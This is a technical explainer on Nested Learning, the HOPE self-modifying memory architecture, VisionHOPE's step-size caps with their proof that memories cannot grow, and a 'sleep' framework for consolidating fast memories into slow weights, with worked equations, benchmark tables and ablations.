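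The formulas support this view, since a block with chunks of 8,192 tokens can apply the same update before and after release. Engineers normally discard the optimizer's momentum when training ends, and with it a record of past gradients. Behrouz and colleagues point out that this can make it harder for the model to learn new abilities if training resumes. A model that never stops learning would have to keep its momentum as well as its weights.

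Training and use also differ in ways that the formulas leave out. Before release, developers choose the data, test the model and can return to an earlier version. Afterwards, users supply much of the text, and if the weights keep changing, the model no longer has the weights that were tested. A model without separate phases is still a design goal, and even the Llama-3 experiments had a separate training phase of 15 billion tokens before the tests.

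### Whether the framework is new

One objection to Nested Learning is that it gives new names to known ideas. Hinton and Plaut's two learning speeds and Schmidhuber's fast-weight networks are decades older. Learned initial states and hypernetworks also predate Nested Learning, and other researchers had already described attention layers as memories that solve regression problems. Behrouz and colleagues cite much of this work, and they call momentum "closely related" to fast-weight programming in the conference version of their paper. Rewriting momentum as a memory also leaves the resulting weights exactly the same.

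Some of the framework's claims depend on broad definitions. Behrouz and colleagues define in-context learning as any adaptation to a given context, and they count every level as doing it. They conclude that in-context learning is a direct consequence of having several levels, not an emergent ability of large models. They acknowledge that doing it well still requires a well-trained slow level, because a short text may not contain enough data for a fast level to learn from alone. Their definition doesn't settle whether the ability to do it well appears only in large models.

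The Nested Learning paper's main reply to the charge that it only renames older methods is that those methods are special cases of a more general system. In this view, meta-learning, hypernetworks and learned optimizers differ in how their levels connect, and engineers can look for untried combinations. The paper also uses "multi-level" to describe the procedure that solves the problems, whereas in classical multi-level optimization the problems themselves form a hierarchy.

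Behrouz and colleagues also reject the idea that backpropagation is just linear attention applied to gradients. In linear attention, the value to be stored doesn't depend on what the memory contains, whereas gradient descent stores an error computed from the current weights, which are the memory. They therefore call ordinary backpropagation self-referential, citing Schmidhuber's 1993 network. The comparison is loose, since that network could also change how it computed its own weight changes, while gradient descent always uses the same rule.

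The stronger reply is that the framework has produced new designs. Behrouz and Mirrokni describe levels as a "previously invisible dimension" for designing models, and the language experiment shows that adding levels can reduce forgetting. But an engineer could have reached the continuum memory system by extending Hinton and Plaut's two speeds to several. The system's results therefore support using several update rates more than they support describing every part of a model as an optimization problem.

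## HOPE's self-modifying memory

The continuum memory system has a fixed update rule, so a separate component changes how HOPE learns. That component replaces attention and passes its output to the slower blocks. Behrouz and Mirrokni describe HOPE as a variant of Titans, an earlier Google design in which the fast memory is a small neural network. In Titans, the weights that produce the keys, values and step sizes are fixed after outer training. HOPE turns most of those weights into memories as well.

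Behrouz and colleagues consider the two parts of HOPE complementary. The self-modifying memory stores little but has a complex update rule, while the slower blocks store much more and have a simple update rule.

### Keys that depend on the context

A transformer uses the same matrices to produce keys and values for every text. In its first layer, a word's key depends only on the word and its position, so "bank" at a given position gets the same key in an article about rivers as in one about loans. Deeper layers partly make up for this because their inputs already contain information from other words. Many recent models also add short convolutions, which mix in information from the nearest words but not from further back.

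Behrouz and colleagues want the first layer to adapt too. They first replace each projection matrix with a memory that updates as the model reads, and all of these memories share one value as their target. In the final design, each memory produces its own target.

### One token, five memories

Five memories process each token x. The content memory, M_c, stores what the layer will later recall, and the other four produce the quantities that the update needs:

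key: k = M_k(x)

value: v = M_v(x)

step size: s = M_s(x)

retention factor: r = M_r(x)

An ordinary fixed matrix produces the query, q = W_Q x, and the layer reads its output from the content memory, y = M_c(q). Each memory then applies its current weights to the shared value to get its self-generated target:

v̂ = M(v)

Here M stands for any of the five memories, so there are five targets. The same rule then updates all five. For memories that are plain matrices, it is

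M_new = M(rI − skkᵀ) − s(Mk − v̂)kᵀ

The last term is the delta rule, which moves the memory's response to k towards v̂. The term rM is the share of the old memory that the update keeps. The remaining term, −sMkkᵀ, removes part of what the memory now returns for k. This term comes from an optimizer that Behrouz and colleagues call Delta Gradient Descent. They chose this optimizer so that each update would take into account what the memory already holds, since the words of a text are strongly correlated.

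With a squared-error objective, the delta rule already subtracts the memory's current response as part of its error, so the full update subtracts it twice. If r were 1 and a key of length one and its target stayed the same, the memory's response would settle at half the target after repeated writes. Other layers can compensate for a constant factor like this, and the extra term did improve HOPE's results.

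In HOPE itself, each memory is a two-layer network that adds its input to its output:

M(z) = z + W₁σ(W₂z)

where σ is a nonlinear function. Peng and colleagues note that the HOPE paper derives the squared-error update explicitly only for matrices, so they use matrices in VisionHOPE.

### The update in numbers

Suppose every memory is a matrix and the input is x = (1, 0), so each memory outputs its first column. The table shows one row of the content memory and every row of the others. Before the update, the key is (1, 0), the value is (1, 1), the step size is 0.5 and the retention factor is 0.9.

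| Row produces | Before | Response to k | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | (2, 6) | 2 | 8 | (3.8, 5.4) |
| Key, first entry | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | (0.9, 0.9) |
| Key, second entry | (0, 0.4) | 0 | 0.4 | (0.2, 0.36) |
| Value, first entry | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 1.8 | (0.8, 0.72) |
| Value, second entry | (1, 1.6) | 1 | 2.6 | (1.2, 1.44) |
| Step size | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.9 | (0.4, 0.36) |
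| Retention factor | (0.9, 1) | 0.9 | 1.9 | (0.86, 0.9) |

The content row returns 2 for the key, and its target is 2 + 6 = 8. To update the row's first entry, the rule keeps 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, adds 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 3 for the delta rule and subtracts 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the extra term, which gives 3.8. The second entry only decays, from 6 to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, because the key has a zero there.

If the same token arrives again, its key is (0.9, 0.2), or about (0.98, 0.22) after HOPE rescales it to length one. The step size has fallen to 0.4 and the retention factor to 0.86, so the layer now forgets slightly faster. The query is the same as before, so the output changes only because the content memory has changed. For a query of (0.6, 0.8), the output rises from 6 to 6.6.

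Since v̂ = Mv for a matrix memory, the update can also be written as a product:

M_new = M[rI + s(v − 2k)kᵀ]

This is nearly the form of the 2022 self-referential weight matrix, so each new column is again a mixture of the old ones. HOPE's two-layer memories are less restricted because each one adds its input to its output. The target is then v plus a learned correction, so content from the text can enter the memory directly.

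### Why the memories produce their own targets

Behrouz and colleagues give two reasons for abandoning the shared target. They consider it poor design for all the memories to share the same keys and values, since the memories do different jobs. They also argue that a model that learns continually should learn how to modify itself when necessary, rather than let the data alone determine how it changes. They cite Schmidhuber's self-referential networks and the 2022 matrix as inspiration. In the printed equations, however, all five memories still share the key k, and only the targets differ.

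Self-generated targets also match the shape of the memory's output. The value v is a list of numbers, but the step-size memory in VisionHOPE has to return a single number. Passing v through that memory produces a single-number target.

The drawback is that the target doesn't depend on a correct answer. HOPE's inner objective compares a memory's response to k with the same memory's response to v, so a useless memory that returns the same output for every input satisfies it perfectly.

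*NL-3 — HOPE*, a set of independent course notes, demonstrates the problem with two small linear networks, one of which had to match the other's output. When training reduced only the mismatch between them, both ended up producing a constant. The error against the true answers was 0.984, the same as for always answering zero. Adding that error to the training objective reduced it to 0.358.

This toy example exaggerates the risk for HOPE. Training in the example changed the network that produced the targets so as to reduce the mismatch, whereas HOPE treats each target as fixed while computing an update. The example's training also pulled all the weights towards zero. Still, the example shows that a memory needs something besides its own targets to stay useful.

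In HOPE, outer training learns initial states from which the updates lead to good next-word predictions. Behrouz and colleagues call learned initial states essential for fast adaptation, stable training and robustness to noisy data. According to the course notes, the HOPE paper doesn't discuss collapse or prove that it can't happen. After release, the self-modifying memory keeps updating, but its inner objective still contains no correct answers.

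### How chunks allow parallel training

HOPE processes text in chunks, as the slower blocks do. If the memories changed after every token, as in the 2022 matrix, a processor would have to finish one token before starting the next. At the start of each chunk, the layer uses the current state of every memory to compute the keys, values, step sizes, retention factors, targets and errors for all the tokens in the chunk. None of these depends on another token's update, so the processor can compute them in parallel. The layer then accumulates the updates in token order, and the result becomes the starting state for the next chunk.

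Two identical tokens within a chunk get the same key and step size (apart from the effect of the convolutions), as they would in DeltaNet. Longer chunks therefore speed up training but mean that the network modifies itself less often. If a single chunk covered the whole text, the network would process all of it with its initial weights.

Chunks also delay recall. In the equations, the output comes from the content memory as it was at the start of the chunk, so it doesn't reflect anything written to that memory earlier in the same chunk. HOPE's convolutions over four tokens carry some information between close neighbours. The content memory's chunk length determines how soon the rest of the information becomes available. Behrouz and colleagues use one chunk length for this memory and another for the other memories.

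The HOPE paper's equations label the starting state with the position at the end of the current chunk, which the layer hasn't reached yet. Peng and colleagues restate the equations with the position at the start of the chunk, which matches the HOPE paper's own explanation.

### What stays fixed within a text

Several parts of the self-modifying memory don't change while the model reads:

- **The form of the update.** Every memory uses a squared error and Delta Gradient Descent throughout.
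- **The query projection.** The HOPE paper calls it the only projection that doesn't adapt.
- **The chunk lengths.** Engineers set them, and no memory produces them.
- **The initial states.** Outer training learns them across many texts, and the updates change only the working copies.

The squared-error formula is less informative in HOPE than in DeltaNet. DeltaNet's fixed slow weights compute each target from the layer's input. In HOPE, the weights being updated also produce the target, so the same formula can push a memory in different directions early and late in a document.

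The fixed query also has to work with changing keys. If the key memory changes halfway through a document, a word gets a new key but keeps the same query, and anything stored under its old key stays there. Outer training therefore has to find initial states from which the keys don't drift too far for the queries to retrieve what was stored.

### Language modelling results

Behrouz and colleagues trained HOPE and its competitors from scratch, first with 760 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and then with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Wikitext measures how well a model predicts the text of Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA measures how well it predicts the last word of passages that require broad context. The last column is average accuracy on eight tests, mostly of common-sense reasoning.

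| Model | Size | Wikitext perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 760M | 24.18 | 24.27 | 50.1 |
| DeltaNet | 760M | 24.52 | 24.38 | 49.6 |
| Titans | 760M | 20.08 | 21.52 | 51.7 |
| HOPE | 760M | 18.68 | 20.07 | 52.3 |
| Transformer | 1.3B | 17.92 | 17.73 | 53.4 |
| DeltaNet | 1.3B | 18.62 | 17.10 | 51.4 |
| Titans | 1.3B | 15.60 | 11.41 | 56.8 |
| HOPE | 1.3B | 14.39 | 10.08 | 58.0 |

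HOPE had the lowest perplexity and the highest average accuracy at both model sizes. Titans is the most informative comparison because it already uses a neural network as its fast memory. HOPE's lead over Titans in average accuracy grew from 0.6 points at the smaller size to 1.2 at the larger one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially since the amount of training data also increased.

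These models are very small by current standards. Behrouz and colleagues expect that, as models and data grow, fixed-size memories won't outperform attention if both solve the same kind of regression problem. They designed HOPE to get around this limit by changing how it learns, but the experiments don't show whether this works in a model hundreds of times larger.

### Retrieval from long texts

A transformer keeps every past key and value, whereas HOPE compresses them into its weights. The difference is clearest when a model has to find specific items in a long text. The researchers trained HOPE and the version with attention on about 50 billion tokens each, then gave both the same retrieval tests. The table shows the scores for texts of 16,000 tokens.

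| Hidden information | Transformer | Titans | HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passkey | 79.8 | 100 | 100 |
| A number | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| A long random identifier | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| One item among similar ones | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| Several items, each with its own question | 29.8 | 9.4 | 14.2 |
| Several values for one key | 21.5 | 8.2 | 11.4 |

HOPE did at least as well as Titans on every task, but beat the transformer only on the easiest one. HOPE trailed the transformer most at finding one item among similar ones, scoring 14.8 percent to the transformer's 61.4. Length is not the only cause, since on texts of 4,000 tokens the scores were 29.4 and 79.4 percent.

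Using a neural network as the memory seems to help more than making that memory self-modifying. RWKV-7, a leading model with a matrix memory, found a number in a 4,000-token text 93.8 percent of the time, but only 12.6 percent of the time in a 16,000-token text. Titans, which uses a neural network as its memory, fell from 99.6 to 75.4 percent, and HOPE, whose neural memory is also self-modifying, fell from 99.2 to 78.2 percent.

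On each of six tests of recall from shorter texts, HOPE again beat all the other models without attention, and the transformer again beat HOPE. The transformer led by less than two points on three of the tests, but on FDA, which involves extracting information from documents, it scored 67.3 to HOPE's 41.9. HOPE beat the transformer on some artificial tasks. For instance, it scored 52.1 to the transformer's 47.9 when the items to recall were only approximate matches.

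BABILong tests reasoning about facts scattered through extremely long texts. After fine-tuning on the task, HOPE still performed well at 10 million tokens, while Titans and a similar fine-tuned model declined quickly beyond one million. Behrouz and colleagues attribute this mainly to HOPE's slower-updating blocks. They also show larger models such as GPT-4 failing at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, but those models are now old and were not fine-tuned on the task. The researchers acknowledge that small models, including HOPE, can do much worse without fine-tuning.

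### Formal languages

HOPE also got perfect scores on the parity task and the other string problems that Irie and colleagues used in 2023, as did the LSTM and the 2022 self-referential weight matrix. On longer parity strings, the transformer scored zero and DeltaNet scored 10.1 percent.

HOPE's lead over DeltaNet means less than it seems to, because DeltaNet's score is close to the 2023 score, and a DeltaNet with a doubled step-size range can solve parity. HOPE's advantage over the 2022 matrix is speed, since Behrouz and colleagues list HOPE as the only one of the three perfect-scoring models that can train in parallel.

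HOPE may not be able to combine the two advantages fully. A model needs information from all the earlier symbols to report the parity after each symbol. Under the chunk equations, the memory provides no information from the current chunk, so parity appears to require very short chunks, which leave little to compute in parallel. Behrouz and colleagues write that HOPE has parallel training "when it is needed", which is consistent with using different chunk lengths for different tasks.

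### What the ablations support

Behrouz and colleagues removed or replaced one part of HOPE at a time to measure what each part contributes. In these tests, a fixed projection is one that only outer training can change.

| Version | Average perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full HOPE | 12.24 | 58.1 |
| Plain gradient descent in the memory | 13.41 | 56.5 |
| No momentum in the memory | 13.58 | 56.9 |
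| No retention factor | 13.71 | 57.2 |
| No slower blocks | 13.04 | 57.3 |
| Fixed key projection | 13.77 | 56.9 |
| Fixed value projection | 13.90 | 55.1 |
| Fixed query projection | 12.19 | 57.4 |

Holding the key or value projection fixed raised perplexity more than any other change, and holding the value projection fixed also reduced accuracy the most. The rest of the model stayed the same, so these results are stronger evidence for the benefit of self-modification than the 2022 experiments were.

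Full HOPE's average perplexity, 12.24, matches the mean of its Wikitext and LAMBADA scores at 1.3 billion parameters. The same mean for Titans is about 13.5. HOPE without the slower blocks still does better than Titans, at 13.04, so the self-modifying memory and its optimizer seem to account for part of HOPE's lead. With a fixed key or value projection, however, HOPE has a higher perplexity than Titans even though it keeps the slower blocks. The parts may depend on one another, or the altered versions may have needed different training settings. The results also have no margins of error, so small differences between rows are hard to interpret.

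Fixing the query projection lowered perplexity slightly, from 12.24 to 12.19, but accuracy dropped by 0.7 points. Perplexity may have changed little because the query affects only what the layer reads from the content memory, while the keys and values also determine what every memory learns.

This test also contradicts the HOPE paper's text, which says the query projection is already fixed. If it were, fixing it would change nothing. The update formula also includes the query among the memories that change. The full model in this comparison therefore probably had an adaptive query. Its score matches the main results, so the model behind those results may have had one too. Peng and colleagues follow the text and keep the query fixed in VisionHOPE. The paper is also inconsistent about momentum, which the researchers removed in one test even though the printed update doesn't contain it.

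None of the tests restores the shared target. The results show that letting the key and value projections change during use helps, but they don't show that the memories have to produce their own targets. A test with the shared target is the most important missing comparison, because Behrouz and colleagues consider self-generated targets the feature that makes HOPE self-modifying. They also didn't test fixed projections for the step size or the retention factor.

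### Code and reproductions

The developer smallhours19 reports in *HOPE* that no official code or weights exist for the model. The repository promised for Titans, HOPE's main competitor in these experiments, had not appeared a year later either, according to *Google Didn't Go Silent. You Stopped Looking* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to work from the equations, which are inconsistent about the query, the chunks and the momentum.

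smallhours19 built a version with 30.6 million parameters, less than a fortieth of Google's larger model. It trained on 0.3 billion bytes of text in about seven hours on one graphics processor. On new text, it needed 1.72 bits to encode each byte, compared with 8 bits for random guessing. It could also use information from earlier in a text. When a text contained a hidden item, the model predicted that item with 2.59 fewer bits per byte than in a control condition at a distance of about 1,000 bytes, and with 2.10 fewer at 6,600 bytes.

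A test in the code confirms that processing a chunk in parallel gives the same result as processing it token by token, within numerical precision. To keep the model stable, the developer had to add several techniques that the HOPE paper doesn't mention. The reproduction shows that the mechanism can learn at a small scale. Its published results don't include a transformer or Titans model of the same size, so they neither confirm nor contradict Google's comparisons.

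The developer kmccleary3301 has published a second version, *Nested Learning Reproduction*, which aims to reproduce the paper's mechanism but not its scores. It keeps the query fixed by default but offers an adaptive one. Users can also switch the retention factor, the momentum and the extra term of Delta Gradient Descent on or off, which would let them repeat most of the ablations.

In its stable default mode, this version stops the gradient each time the memory modifies itself. The model still changes as it reads, but outer training can't trace a later error back through those changes, as it normally would to learn which initial states lead to useful ones. An experimental mode lets the gradient through, but only when training runs as a single process, which makes it hard to use at the scale of Google's experiments.

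## VisionHOPE and the numerical instability of self-modification

Behrouz and colleagues rescale HOPE's keys to length one, but they give no bound on how far its self-modifying memories can grow. In September 2026, Peng and colleagues applied the self-modifying memory to images and found that the unconstrained update made training diverge. They then derived step-size limits that provably keep the memories from growing.

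### From text to images

VisionHOPE is a backbone, a general-purpose network that turns an image into features for tasks such as classification. In its plain version, convolutional layers first reduce a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 14 by 14 grid of tokens. An image has no natural reading order, so each VisionHOPE layer scans the grid four times, row by row and column by column, each forwards and backwards. Each row or column is one chunk.

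Each scan direction has its own five memories, and each layer divides its work among heads. The middle-sized plain model has 13 layers with 12 heads per direction, so it has 624 sets of five memories. Each set updates 14 times per image, then returns to its learned initial states for the next image.

Peng and colleagues left out HOPE's slower blocks because an image has no next word to predict, and so no obvious correct answer for each patch. VisionHOPE therefore tests the self-modifying memory alone.

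### How a memory can grow

VisionHOPE's memories are matrices, which makes their growth easy to analyse. A memory M returns Mk for the key, and its self-generated target is Mv, so its error is Mk − Mv = M(k − v). With d for the difference k − v, the whole update becomes a multiplication:

M_new = MT,  T = rI − s(k + d)kᵀ

Here r is the retention factor and s is the step size, as before. This is the same kind of product as in the 2022 self-referential weight matrix. The same T multiplies all five memories.

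Take a row of M that has length one and points in the direction of k + d. The update turns it into r times itself minus s|k + d| times k. The new row has a length of at least s|k||k + d| − r, so it has grown if

s|k||k + d| > 1 + r

Above this threshold, T always stretches at least one direction. Below it, whether T can stretch anything depends on the angle between k and k + d, unless s|k||k + d| is at most 1 − r, in which case growth is impossible. In the worked example for HOPE, the content row went from (2, 6) to (3.8, 5.4), and its length rose from 6.3 to 6.6. The product s|k||k + d| was about 0.71, between the lower limit of 0.1 and the threshold of 1.9.

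A one-dimensional example shows how quickly the memory can grow. Let r = 0.9, s = 0.6, k = 1 and v = −2 at every update. Then d = 3 and k + d = 4, so each update multiplies the memory by 0.9 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.5. After ten updates, the memory is about 58 times its original size.

In a self-modifying network, the value changes. Suppose the value memory follows the same rule while k, r and s stay fixed, and the same token keeps arriving. Over five updates, the value goes from −2 to 3, 4.5, 10.8, 66.7 and about 2,650. Rescaling the key doesn't prevent this, because the growth comes from the value.

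### Why the ordinary delta rule is safer

In DeltaNet, the slow weights supply the value, so a larger memory doesn't enlarge the target in the same layer. With a key of length one and a step size between 0 and 1, the update shrinks or preserves the old content before adding the new.

An appendix to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) derives a limit for this case that doesn't depend on the length of the text. In the steady state, the average sum of the memory's squared entries is at most

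2 × (average of |v|²) / λ

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of kkᵀ. If keys of length one spread evenly over 16 directions and the values also have length one, λ is 1/16 and the limit is 32. If the keys almost never point in some direction, λ is small and the limit becomes loose.

According to the appendix, the delta rule's error correction produces this limit without a retention factor. HOPE also corrects errors, but it replaces the external value v with Mv, so the amount it writes grows with the memory.

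Fast weights can grow too large even without self-generated targets. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025) warns that repeated updates can make them explode in magnitude, and rescales the weights to a standard length after each update. *Modular TTT* (2026) shows that when a layer computes all the errors in a chunk from the same starting weights, the total update can grow in proportion to the chunk's length. One remedy is to start with a small step size. With chunks of 256 tokens and a step size of 0.001, the product of chunk length and step size is only 0.256. However, outer training can later raise the step size, so this limits the update only at the start of training.

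### Two limits on the step size

Peng and colleagues limit each step before the memory takes it. They split T into two parts:

A = rI − skkᵀ  B = −sdkᵀ

Part A determines how much of the old memory remains. Part B comes from the gap between key and value and contains the feedback from the self-generated target. The first limit, the soft cap, controls B. It computes L = (1 − r)/|d|, with a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, and replaces the step size s with

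s_soft = L(1 − e^(−s/L))

Steps much smaller than L hardly change, while larger ones approach L without reaching it. In the one-dimensional case, L is 0.1/3, or about 0.033.

| Original step size | Factor without the cap | Capped step size | Factor with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | −1.50 | 0.033 | 0.77 |

With a step size of 0.6, ten capped updates shrink the memory to 7 percent of its original size, while the uncapped updates enlarge it by a factor of 58.

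The second limit, the spectral clamp, controls A. It cuts the step size to 2r/|k|² if the step size is still above that value after the soft cap. This can happen when the key and value are almost equal, because d is then close to zero and L is very large. With k = v = 1, r = 0.9 and s = 3, the soft cap has little effect, and without the clamp the update would multiply the memory by 0.9 − 3 = −2.1. The clamp reduces the step size to 1.8 and the factor to −0.9.

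These limits slow learning. In the worked example for HOPE, one update raised the content memory's response to the key from 2 to 3.8. With the soft cap, the step size falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, and the response rises only to 2.2. The limit also tightens as the memory retains more. L is ten times smaller at r = 0.99 than at r = 0.9, so a memory that keeps nearly everything can write very little at each token.

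### The proof that memories cannot grow

The proof bounds how much A and B can each stretch a vector. A multiplies a vector perpendicular to k by r, and a vector parallel to k by r − s|k|², which the clamp keeps between −r and r. So A never makes a vector longer than r times its original length.

Part B can multiply a vector's length by at most s|d||k|. The soft cap keeps s below (1 − r)/|d|, and the key's length is at most one, so this product is less than 1 − r. Together, A and B multiply a vector's length by less than r + (1 − r) = 1. The size of each memory (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) therefore never exceeds its initial size, however many tokens the network processes.

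The proof requires exact arithmetic and a retention factor below one. Computers round numbers, so Peng and colleagues lower the soft cap's limit by 0.1 percent and the clamp's limit by a millionth.

Chunks need a separate argument. Within a chunk, the layer computes every error from the memory M_b at the start of the chunk, while A acts on the latest memory:

M_new = MA + M_bB

This is no longer a multiplication of M by a single matrix. But each memory still equals its own starting state times a matrix G, which all five memories share. G starts as the identity matrix and changes by

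G_new = GA + B

If G doesn't stretch any vector, then GA multiplies a vector's length by at most r and B by less than 1 − r, so the new G doesn't stretch any vector either. The appendix to the VisionHOPE paper reaches the same conclusion by adding up every token's contribution. For three tokens with r = 0.9, the upper limits are 0.729 for the starting memory and 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1 for the three writes, which add up to 1.

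The result holds for chunks of any length, unlike the small starting step in *Modular TTT*. In the one-dimensional case without the limits, a chunk of 14 identical tokens multiplies the memory by about −2.57. This growth is far smaller than 14 separate updates would produce, but it still leads to divergence over many chunks. With the limits, the chunk multiplies the memory by about −0.51.

### What the ablations found

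Peng and colleagues tested each part of the design on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. The versions below are all variants of the middle-sized plain model, which has 22 million parameters.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 82.3 |
| No soft cap | Diverged |
| Hard limit in place of the soft cap | 81.8 |
| No spectral clamp | 82.3 |
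| Soft limit in place of the spectral clamp | 81.9 |
| Fixed key and value projections | 81.9 |
| Fixed step-size and retention projections | 82.0 |
| All four projections fixed | 81.7 |
| No extra term from Delta Gradient Descent | 81.9 |

Without the soft cap, values in the forward pass diverged early in training even with the clamp in place, which is direct evidence that the feedback is a problem in practice. smallhours19 also had to add stability measures to a small text version of HOPE, so the problem may not be specific to images.

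The hard limit also prevented divergence, but it set every excessive step to exactly L, regardless of how far the step-size memory's output exceeded the limit. This happened in 49.7 percent of updates in the trained model. The soft cap preserves some of the difference between excessive steps, which probably explains its higher accuracy.

The spectral clamp changed only 0.0044 percent of updates in the full model, or about one in 23,000. It rarely activates because the step size starts near 0.017 and, at a retention factor of 0.9, would have to reach around 1.8 to trigger it. The clamp completes the proof, but this experiment gives no sign that training needs it.

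The full model scores 0.6 points higher than the version with all four projections fixed, so self-modification adds about 300 correct answers on the 50,000 validation images. The content memory still changes in the fixed version, so much of the benefit again comes from having fast weights at all. Scanning in four directions matters about as much, since a single scan reached only 81.6 percent. Peng and colleagues give no margins of error for these comparisons.

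As with HOPE, none of the versions replaced the self-generated targets with ordinary ones. That comparison would be especially useful here because the self-generated targets create the feedback that the soft cap has to control.

More frequent self-modification made little difference. Updating after every token gave 82.4 percent, compared with 82.3 for chunks of 14 and 82.0 for chunks of 28. The default chunk size of 14 ran 2.86 times as fast as updating after every token.

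### Results on images

VisionHOPE had the highest accuracy among the plain networks at all three sizes. The table shows some of the competitors.

| Network | About 6–9 million parameters | About 22–28 million | About 86–102 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (a transformer) | 72.2 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Vim (a recurrent network) | 76.1 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| Mamba-Reg (a recurrent network) | 77.4 | 81.4 | 83.0 |
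| Vision-TTT (fast weights) | 77.7 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| VisionHOPE | 78.4 | 82.3 | 83.4 |

Vision-TTT is the closest comparison because it also updates a memory as it processes the image, though its update rules are largely fixed. VisionHOPE scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher. At the middle size, VisionHOPE with all four projections fixed scored about the same as Vision-TTT, so self-modification could account for most of the difference at that size.

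The differences were smaller for hierarchical networks, which process the image at several resolutions. VisionHOPE reached 84.1, 85.2 and 85.6 percent at the three sizes, tying the best competitor at the smallest and leading by 0.2 and 0.1 points at the others. It also tied or led in a standard test of finding and outlining objects. On ADE20K, which requires a label for every pixel, it led a fast-weight competitor by 1.4 points at the smallest size but by only 0.1 at the other two.

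These results show that a self-modifying memory can work well on images once its step size is limited. The experiments don't test long-term learning, because the memories reset with each image.

### What a bound on size leaves open

The proof limits how large a memory can become but barely constrains its contents. In the one-dimensional case, the limited update multiplied the memory by −0.51 over one chunk. The memory shrank, as the proof guarantees, but every value it returned changed sign. If a later layer mapped positive numbers to "cat" and negative ones to "dog", its answers would be reversed.

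A memory can also forget everything without violating the bound, since a matrix of zeros always satisfies it. The bound is relative to the initial state, which outer training sets, so a larger initial state gives the memory more room to change.

The input image still influences how strongly the network changes itself. Peng and colleagues mapped the final step sizes in the last layer and found that larger steps often coincided with prominent objects. This is useful for recognition, but it also means that an image's content helps determine where the network rewrites its memories most. The limits restrict the size of those changes but don't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones or ensure that the network keeps its objective.

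### Whether the proof covers HOPE

The proof doesn't cover the original HOPE, because HOPE's published update has neither the soft cap nor the clamp, and its memories are two-layer networks instead of matrices. The derivation of T depends on rewriting Mk − Mv as M(k − v), which is valid only for linear memories.

This step fails for M(z) = z + max(z, 0), a memory with HOPE's form. With k = 1 and v = −2, M(k) − M(v) is 4, but M(k − v) is 6. The update of such a memory doesn't reduce to multiplication by a matrix T that depends only on k, v, r and s, so a bound on T can't limit the memory's growth.

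The gradient for each layer also depends on the current weights of the other. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) describes how this makes nonlinear memories hard to train in parallel. Its method starts with estimated gradients for a whole text and refines them repeatedly, and the paper proves that the estimates converge for a two-layer variant under certain conditions. This doesn't show that a nonlinear memory with self-generated targets stays bounded, because the proof concerns the accuracy of the gradient calculation and the memories in the paper learn values from ordinary projections.

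Rescaling a two-layer memory's weights after each update, as in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, would limit their size whatever the form of the update. VisionHOPE's ablations don't include this alternative. HOPE trained successfully with up to 1.3 billion parameters, so the lack of a proof doesn't mean its nonlinear memories will diverge. But those experiments can't rule out divergence on inputs unlike those tested, whereas VisionHOPE's bound holds for every image.

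## The sleep framework for consolidating memories into slow weights

VisionHOPE's memories reset before every new image. *Language Models Need Sleep* (June 2026), by a team that includes two of HOPE's designers, describes how a language model could keep what it learns. The model alternates between an active phase, in which it processes input, and a sleep phase, in which it receives no input and trains on text it has generated. That October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method as a way to take in new facts while mitigating catastrophic forgetting.

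The continuum memory system already passes some information to slower blocks during use. The researchers argue that this only postpones forgetting, because the number of weights stays the same. The updates also depend on the text the model is reading at the time, which gives the model little chance to connect new knowledge with old. Sleep is meant to add capacity and give the model time to make those connections.

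### From the active phase to sleep

In the active phase, attention or another fast memory holds the recent text, and the blocks of the continuum memory system accumulate gradients. Before a block updates, the model stops processing text and enters the sleep phase, because the update could overwrite what the block stores. If one block updates every 1,000 tokens and a slower one every 10,000, the faster block passes its contents to the slower one ten times before the slower one updates.

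The sleep phase has two parts, consolidation and dreaming, each with two kinds of training.

| Training step | Weights that change | Data | Generated by the model? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active phase | Each block, at the end of its chunk | Incoming text | No | Error in predicting the next word |
| Consolidation: distillation | A new expert in the slower block | Texts from the old and new versions of the model | Yes | Difference between the two versions' predictions |
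| Consolidation: imitation | The same expert | Texts from the old version, cut off partway | Yes | Similarity of the new version's continuation |
| Dreaming: trial | Add-on weights in a temporary copy | One synthetic text | Yes | Error in predicting the next word |
| Dreaming: reinforcement | The model that writes the texts | Synthetic texts and their trial results | Texts yes, test no | 1 if the copy improved on a task, otherwise 0 |

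### Consolidation

Each block is a mixture of experts, a set of small networks from which a router selects a few for each input. Consolidation adds one expert to the slower block. The expert consists of two narrow matrices, so it has few weights. If a layer is 4,096 numbers wide and the expert's inner width is 64, it has about 524,000 weights, 3 percent as many as a full square matrix.

The procedure has four steps:

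1. Compute the faster block's update without applying it.
2. Set up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it stands. The student has the faster block's new weights and the new expert in the slower block, but lacks any experts that earlier sleeps added to the faster block.
3. Train the new expert, and nothing else, until the student behaves like the teacher.
4. Apply the faster block's update, reset its added experts and activate the new expert.

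The new expert therefore has to make up for whatever the update and the reset would remove. Distillation usually trains a small student to imitate a large teacher, but here the student is larger. The researchers call this process knowledge seeding.

The distillation score compares the probabilities the two versions give to each possible next word. Suppose the teacher gives one word 80 percent and another 20 percent, while the student gives each 50 percent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference, is then about 0.19. It would be zero if they agreed. The student generates some of the texts, so the teacher's predictions can also correct mistakes in them.

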